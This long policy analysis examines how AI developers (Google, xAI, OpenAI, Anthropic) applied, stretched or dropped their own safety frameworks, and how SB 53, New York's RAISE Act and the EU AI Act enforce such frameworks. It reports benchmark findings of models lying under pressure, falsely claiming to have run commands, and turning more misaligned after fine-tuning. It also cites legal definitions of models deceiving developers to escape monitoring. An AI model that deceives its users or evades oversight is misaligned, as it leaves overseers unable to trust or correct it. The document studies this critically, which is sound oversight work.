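OpenAI and its critics agreed that the Preparedness Framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about which safeguards the model needed. A company can avoid that kind of dispute by deciding that its rules don't cover a release. It can then leave the rules unchanged and say it hasn't broken them.

Every framework needs some limit on its scope, because large developers constantly release previews, cheaper versions and new settings, and fully testing each one would take staff away from the most capable models. An exemption is more convincing if the company wrote it down before needing it. Exemptions can be hard to check, though, because when a company skips a test or report for a release it considers minor, outsiders lose the results that might have proved the company wrong.

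### Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers promised to publish reports on significant new models that were more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, in apparent violation of its public promises.

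Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch a few days earlier that Google considered the release experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety, wanted feedback from a limited release, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. This makes some sense, because a card describes one version of a model and Google expected to change this one.

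But the 2023 promise covered public releases and made no exception for experimental ones. The release was also limited only briefly, since Google opened the model to all users of its Gemini app within days. An experimental model is as useful to someone who wants to misuse it as a finished model of the same ability.

Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before the model became generally available. This was earlier than Doshi's explanation required, possibly because of the criticism. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the first version was sparse and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

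Google published its safety documents sooner for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model in November 2025 and that same month published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes its tests for severe risks.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini mode that uses more computation before answering hard questions. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new evaluations with the update, although it had committed in its framework to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

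The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro somewhat exaggerates the change, because Deep Think uses extra computing and Gemini 3 Pro does not. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think in November. The increase from that score was still almost 40 points in three months, which should count as material.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

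Before the dispute began, Google had described Deep Think in a way that supports the first reply. In the November card, Google DeepMind called it "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. If Google had changed only the setting, people were using the same weights that it had tested in November. But Google DeepMind had documented an earlier Deep Think separately, in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The commitment also depended on what an update could do, and a developer can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The wording Gallagher quotes contains no exception for settings.

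A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The inference is reasonable but unproven. It contradicts what Google told the Midas Project, and Google could have put the same advance into two products.

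Google's second reply is the better defence. A company can evaluate a model without publishing the results, so if Google ran new tests before the launch, it may have complied with its framework. If it relied only on the tests from November, it reinterpreted the commitment. Outsiders can't tell which it did, because Google released no results from the additional evaluations.

Google issued a new version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. On its website, Google DeepMind says it gives full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Terms like "material increase" will keep causing disputes unless a company ties them to a named test and a number. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a rule that included both.

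### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first framework did not apply to any model that the company had or was building. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) said it expected the framework to cover future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The company released its next major model, Grok 4, in July. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so without publishing any safety tests, although at Seoul xAI had promised transparency about its risk assessments. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions. It later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft would not have covered the model.

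The update arrived on 20 August 2025, three months late. In it, xAI (2025) made deploying a system conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers record the model's answer in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, then ask about its beliefs in a separate, neutral setting and compare the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

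This was a generous limit, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Questions on which a model has no consistent belief also lower its official rate. If it had consistent beliefs on 800 questions and lied on 480 of them, it would have lied on 60% of the questions where it could, but its official rate would be 48%.

The table gives the rates xAI has published. It dates each model by its card, except Grok 4, which xAI released before the rule existed.

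| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Below the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
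| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | No result | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | Limit removed |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | Limit removed |

### The coding exemption

xAI reported the first result above the limit six days after publishing the rule. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that this coding model lied more often than Grok 4. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every query that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited. It concluded that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI did not mention the limit.

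A rule designed for chatbots may fit a coding model like Grok Code Fast 1 badly. MASK measures lying in conversation, and a programmer who wants a bug fixed rarely pressures a model to misstate its beliefs. Grok Code Fast 1 was also weaker than Grok 4 on all of xAI's tests of knowledge and skills that could help someone cause harm.

xAI undercut this argument in the same card, however. It wrote that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4, including MASK. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that takes actions than in one that only talks. A programmer who delegates work to an agent relies on its report of what it did. xAI has since begun to measure this kind of honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model claims to have made edits or run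 commands that it never did.

The August framework had no exemption for coding models. The closest provision was a general statement that the benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI gave the example of a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might release to trusted defenders. The company could have tried to justify Grok Code Fast 1 under this provision, but it didn't cite the provision or compare benefits with risks. Under this report's labels, xAI disregarded its rule, though it published the number that showed this.

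The Information reported the violation about a month later, under the headline "XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model". Zach Stein-Perlman, whose watchdog project AI Lab Watch had pointed it out, told the outlet that xAI was breaking its policy "and trying to do so quietly". Microsoft, which offers the model to its own customers, says on the model's catalogue page, *Grok Code Fast 1*, that its evaluations found the model less safe than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way.

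The coding argument doesn't apply to xAI's next release, Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model that could answer with or without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it passed with reasoning but had a dishonesty rate of 63% without it. xAI called the difference "noticeable", again did not mention the limit, and judged the overall risk low.

xAI had also found a partial remedy. Telling the model in its standing instructions to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. In one passage of the card xAI said it had adopted this measure, but in another it said the instructions it actually deployed contained nothing explicit about avoiding deception. Even with the remedy, the version without reasoning would have failed. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves. It gave no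 reason why the limit should not apply, which makes this a clearer breach than the coding model, although it attracted less attention.

### From a limit to a judgement

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed in November 2025 with a dishonesty rate of 49%, which Gallagher's article mistakenly calls an honesty rate. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result about three percentage points either way, so the test could not show that the model's true rate was below half. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 had higher dishonesty rates than Grok 4. xAI had still followed its rule, because the measured rate was under the limit.

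On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced the framework with one written to comply with California's new law. The new framework kept the MASK limit word for word (xAI, 2025). After the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1, xAI could have used the new framework to exempt coding models or versions that answer without reasoning, but it exempted neither.

The next model lied much less often, at a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The company suggests that the model may have become more honest because it follows instructions better. It gave no result for the multi-agent mode, in which several subagents work on a task, explaining that MASK replaces the model's standing instructions and so interferes with those of the subagents. That is a sound technical reason for omitting the result, but the framework had no exception for systems that the test could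 not measure.

Using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a threshold breach to a release decision, and therefore called the thresholds effectively non-binding. The releases of August and September 2025 fit that description.

xAI then removed the limit. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gives no maximum rate for MASK and no other numerical threshold. An earlier limit on answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry, fewer than one in 20, has gone too. xAI says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, it described its MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

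Dropping the limit is defensible. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted soon after the rule appeared, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. A company that relies on one weak benchmark could release a dangerous model that a broader judgement might catch. But xAI does not make this case in the new framework, or explain the change at all. It revised the rule in public, and an open revision calls for reasons, which the Seoul commitments also required.

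xAI changed the grading at about the same time. The new version of the test, called MASK-Rectified, does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a fair correction, because an actor reading a script isn't lying. It also means that nobody can tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. xAI could have settled this by grading one model both ways. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rise to 1.90%, which would be far below the old limit but which no longer has any stated consequence. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists a successor, Grok 4.7.

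Anthropic's revisions came when the old wording was about to restrict the company, whereas xAI dropped its limit when its latest tested model was comfortably below it. The limit may have had some influence before then, since xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and its later models scored better. But xAI had already released two models that did not meet it, and any developer has commercial reasons to want a model that lies less.

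### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate system card. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model, was not more intelligent than OpenAI's o3, and did about as well as the older GPT-4o on standard safety tests.

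OpenAI's argument is better than Google's or xAI's. Its framework was already about frontier models, and a model weaker than those the company has assessed should add little risk of severe harm. OpenAI had also made no clear promise to publish a card for every model.

But OpenAI had not said where the frontier began. Its revised Preparedness Framework, published the day after GPT-4.1 was released, named o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models without giving a precise test. OpenAI's earlier practice also did not support omitting a system card for GPT-4.1 in April on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. In February 2025, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5, even though the first version of that card described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model. OpenAI later removed that remark.

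GPT-4.1 was also a substantial improvement for programmers. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 54.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. Within two weeks of the release, Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after both were further trained on insecure code. Although this does not show that the ordinary model was dangerous, it shows that a model can behave worse than its predecessor in some respects without being the most capable one available. Developers would normally discuss such differences in a system card.

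OpenAI has since published cards for its main releases, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It also published one for GPT-5.3-Codex, making no exception for a coding model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has a section on model reporting. OpenAI can no longer decide entirely by itself what counts as a frontier model, because since January 2026 California law has defined the term by the amount of computing used in training.

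## Laws that hold companies to what they publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each large developer of frontier models to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state can seek a penalty if a developer does not. Lawmakers who want safer products usually write the standard themselves, but SB 53 leaves most of it to the companies.

New York and the European Union have adopted similar arrangements. Williams and Freund point out that all three built on documents companies were already publishing. Stricter state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Such laws penalize companies for breaking a promise, but companies still choose what to promise and can usually change it later.

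### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

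The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

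A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what should happen when a model crosses one. A company could set undemanding thresholds and still comply by describing them clearly and acting on them.

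A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can do this in a system card. Publishing the card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably be illegal for a model above the computing threshold. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google could hardly have described a release to all users of its app that way. The Deep Think dispute would be harder to settle, because each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

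SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that sincerely misreads its own rules could still be liable for departing from them. OpenAI's belief in its narrow reading of the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore not necessarily protect it.

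The law does much less to stop a company from changing its framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. As written, the law appears to let the company drop a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification, whereas US courts can reject a government agency's reasons as inadequate. In June 2026, xAI left its limit on lying out of its new framework without explaining why. This probably broke the law if dropping a condition for release counts as a material change and xAI didn't publish a justification elsewhere within 30 days.

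The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The cap is far below the invented example's figure, where a penalty had to exceed $30 million to secure compliance. Gallagher also objects that the cap is too low, comparing it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

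That comparison leaves out some of the consequences for the company. A lawsuit could force it to hand over internal documents, and a court's finding that it broke its own safety rules would be more damaging than an accusation from a watchdog. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than $1 million.

The Attorney General first has to learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state relying on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Companies may redact trade secrets and security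 details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare it with the published version.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought it much closer to California's SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a maximum penalty of $1 million, which also resembles California's.

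The two states differ more in who supervises the companies. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power extends to the content of frameworks, the department could close gaps that California's Attorney General can only argue about in court. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute.

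The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

The Code requires more of a framework than SB 53 does. Signatories must define risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and they agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such a document for an imaginary developer. Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its own policy, but because it has signed the Code, it still has a conditional duty to hold back a dangerous model. However,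 Anthropic writes the criteria itself, which limits how strict that duty is.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five working days of adopting it, so European regulators can check more than California's can without a lawsuit. European citizens may be able to check less than Californians, because the public may see only a summary.

| | California | New York | European Union |
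|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

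The European penalty is large enough to affect a launch decision. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California had announced no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. New York cannot yet enforce its Act. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it has little enforcement record to judge.

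California Attorney General Rob Bonta is formally investigating the Hugging Face breach. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement says the investigation covers incidents that resulted from OpenAI's operations and its models, and that the department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It does not accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

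Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the breach, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

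This definition limits what companies must report, but they must follow their own frameworks whether or not anybody is hurt. Bonta could still ask whether OpenAI ran the test the way its framework required.

### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose instead of using its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would remain voluntary.

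Anthropic said the new document would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the voluntary policy would describe what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal duty. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" there for harms far larger than SB 53's minimum, such as threats to human existence.

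The two documents cover different risks, and the legal one is broader. According to a list of commitments that Anthropic maintains, the compliance framework assesses cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

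The Midas Project thinks the compliance framework is also much weaker. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, the law holds Anthropic only to its vague commitments and not to its detailed ones. She concludes that Anthropic responded to the law by trying to minimise its commitments.

Part of this charge is persuasive. If Anthropic had named its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could have sued over any breach from January 2026. He could have asked a court to decide, for example, whether the promise to protect model weights covered insiders at the cloud companies that store them. A separate document with fewer specific promises avoids that legal risk. Anthropic may sincerely want a more focused policy, but that does not explain why the legal document could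 not repeat the policy's firmest commitments, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards.

The law does little to explain why Anthropic later removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the removal in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could still have deleted the promise by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

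xAI took the opposite approach and kept its numerical limit on lying in the framework it wrote for SB 53. Removing the limit six months later eliminated a possible source of penalties, though nothing confirms that this was the motive.

The law also has some bearing on Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers everything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a knowingly false claim in a Risk Report could be a violation. A court might also decide that the voluntary policy is itself a framework under SB 53, which defines the term as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", though no court has considered the question.

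### Deceptive claims to customers

Older laws penalise companies for breaking some published promises, and SB 53 leaves those laws in place. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

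Privacy policies are the closest precedent. In the late 1990s most American companies had no legal duty to publish one, but the Federal Trade Commission treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of sharing information the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the fine depended on the earlier order.

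The Commission has also challenged a company for how it applied a revised policy. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. Gateway's customers had relied on the stricter policy when they provided their data. Most people a safety framework is supposed to protect have bought nothing from the developer and may never have heard of the framework, so they would find it harder to show that they relied on its old wording.

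California's consumer laws allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An AI company could face similar liability for telling business customers that a model had passed a safety test when it had not. A broken promise to pause at some future level of danger would make a weaker case, because the company can say it meant the promise when it made it and later changed its mind.

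### Statements to investors

A safety statement in a share filing carries more legal risk than the same statement on a company's blog. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares to the public is liable to buyers if its registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the filing from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, but for statements made elsewhere, such as in a system card, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

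Including a threshold determination in a share filing carries legal risk, even though the determination is partly a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic's public finding in August 2026 left out how close its private estimate was to the research threshold. That omission would have been riskier in a share filing.

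Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for repeating general warnings about security risks after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. Such rulings give lawyers a reason to update warnings promptly, and may help explain why Anthropic quickly updated the warning in its filing about overlooking an acceleration.

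Investor law is much less useful for enforcing general promises of good conduct. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's published ethics code. In 2017 the same appeals court that later ruled on Alphabet rejected their claim because it regarded such codes as inherently aspirational. A court might view a vague safety framework the same way, but it would not view a specific claim that a company has tested a model or installed a safeguard as aspirational.

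The law also protects people who buy shares, whose interests can differ from the public's. Investors might have more reason to sue over an unexpected pause that cut revenue than over a reckless release that increased it. A company can satisfy the law by warning that it may weaken its safety policy at any time.

### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended laws that let companies decide what goes in their frameworks. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on which Ball advised, adds that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave society exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way to make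 companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later.

The companies' own mistakes support Ball's argument. If lawmakers had written into law Anthropic's 2023 demand for tests showing "no risk of catastrophe" or xAI's limit on lying, developers might have spent years complying with a bad standard while the legislature worked on a replacement.

Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think companies should write their own either. She points to accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for governments to set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. She doesn't think auditors alone would be enough, because a company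 audited against an undemanding framework will pass.

Accounting is a helpful model for the institutions but less so for the content. Accountants broadly agree on how to measure revenue, whereas Anthropic was still unsure after a long laboratory trial how much its models helped people make biological weapons. A standards board would face the same uncertainty, though it would have no model launch to protect.

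Ball's argument is about who should choose the thresholds and safeguards. It doesn't justify letting a company interpret its own framework or judge whether it has complied. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, an independent reviewer who could see unpublished test results and rule before the release would have helped more than a better threshold. Such a reviewer could apply frameworks that companies write, as long as the wording was precise enough.

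Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it urged Congress not to override state laws unless Congress enacted a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. According to Gallagher, the White House had recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks. Such a federal law would override SB 53.

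California may go beyond enforcing companies' own promises. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more strictly, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The bill's supporters call the proposed limits "speed limits".

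## Counts of kept and broken commitments, in AI and in other fields

Disputes like those over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think can't show how often AI developers keep their commitments. They became public because a watchdog or journalist compared a release with a published rule and found a conflict. Kept promises, such as running promised tests, mostly go unnoticed, so the known cases overstate the share of broken promises. Breaches that outsiders can't observe, such as lapses in internal security, also go unnoticed, which has the opposite effect.

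To calculate how often companies break their promises, researchers need to know how many promises came due as well as how many were broken. In a systematic count, they get both numbers by choosing a sample before looking at the results and applying the same test to every member. Three studies have scored AI companies this way, though none quite measures the share of promises kept. Researchers in medicine, climate policy and corporate governance have longer records.

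### Three scorings of AI companies

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

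The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

The study measures what the companies disclosed more than what they did, so the 53% figure does not show that they kept 53% of their promises. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so silence counted as zero. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and for security measures they may have had good reason not to.

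The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because many of the companies made no audio or images and so had nothing to mark.

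A score from a single date also can't show what a company does when a promise becomes inconvenient. The evidence for the scores ends three months before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Anthropic was the only company to earn the point for detecting insider threats, and less than five months later it narrowed its security standard to exclude many insiders.

In the study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done without the commitments.

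Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the twelve safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If a framework did not mention a subject, it received 0% for that criterion, whatever the company did in practice. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

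Ten of the twelve frameworks earned at least half marks for explaining how their companies decide whether to develop or release a model. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, though Anthropic has since gone some way towards this in its 2026 rules on external review.

These marks are a poor measure of broken promises, because a company that promises almost nothing will score badly and can easily keep its word. The opposite can happen too, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds that were in xAI's draft framework but not in the final version. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

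The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index combines policy texts, disclosure and conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, including test results, reported incidents and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

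The index has no fixed rule for missing information. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and the institute accepts that it is hard to distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. The institute leaves out some practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their spending on protecting model weights, and assumes that official statements are true. Some indicators are unrelated to keeping promises, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

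The index shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally and had all retreated from earlier bans on military use, a pattern that no single case could establish. The overall grades hardly reflect this because they also cover dozens of other matters. Anthropic had a C+ both before and after it removed its promise to pause.

| Study | What it measures | How it treats missing information | Main result |
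|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of action | Scores it as zero | Average of 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the frameworks | Scores it as zero | Median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, disclosure and conduct | Leaves it to the graders | Grades from C+ to F |

Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that kept the Seoul commitment to publish a framework and six that did not. This is the closest thing to a simple count of kept promises. The promise is unusually easy to count because anyone can check whether a document exists, and publishing a framework requires much less of a company than following it.

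### Clinical trials that switched outcomes

Researchers judge a treatment in a clinical trial by its outcomes, such as the number of deaths within a year. They should choose these outcomes before the trial starts, because a team that chooses afterwards can present a lucky result as the one it was looking for. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of appearing to work on at least one of 20 independent outcomes. The United States and many other places therefore require researchers to register their outcomes publicly in advance.

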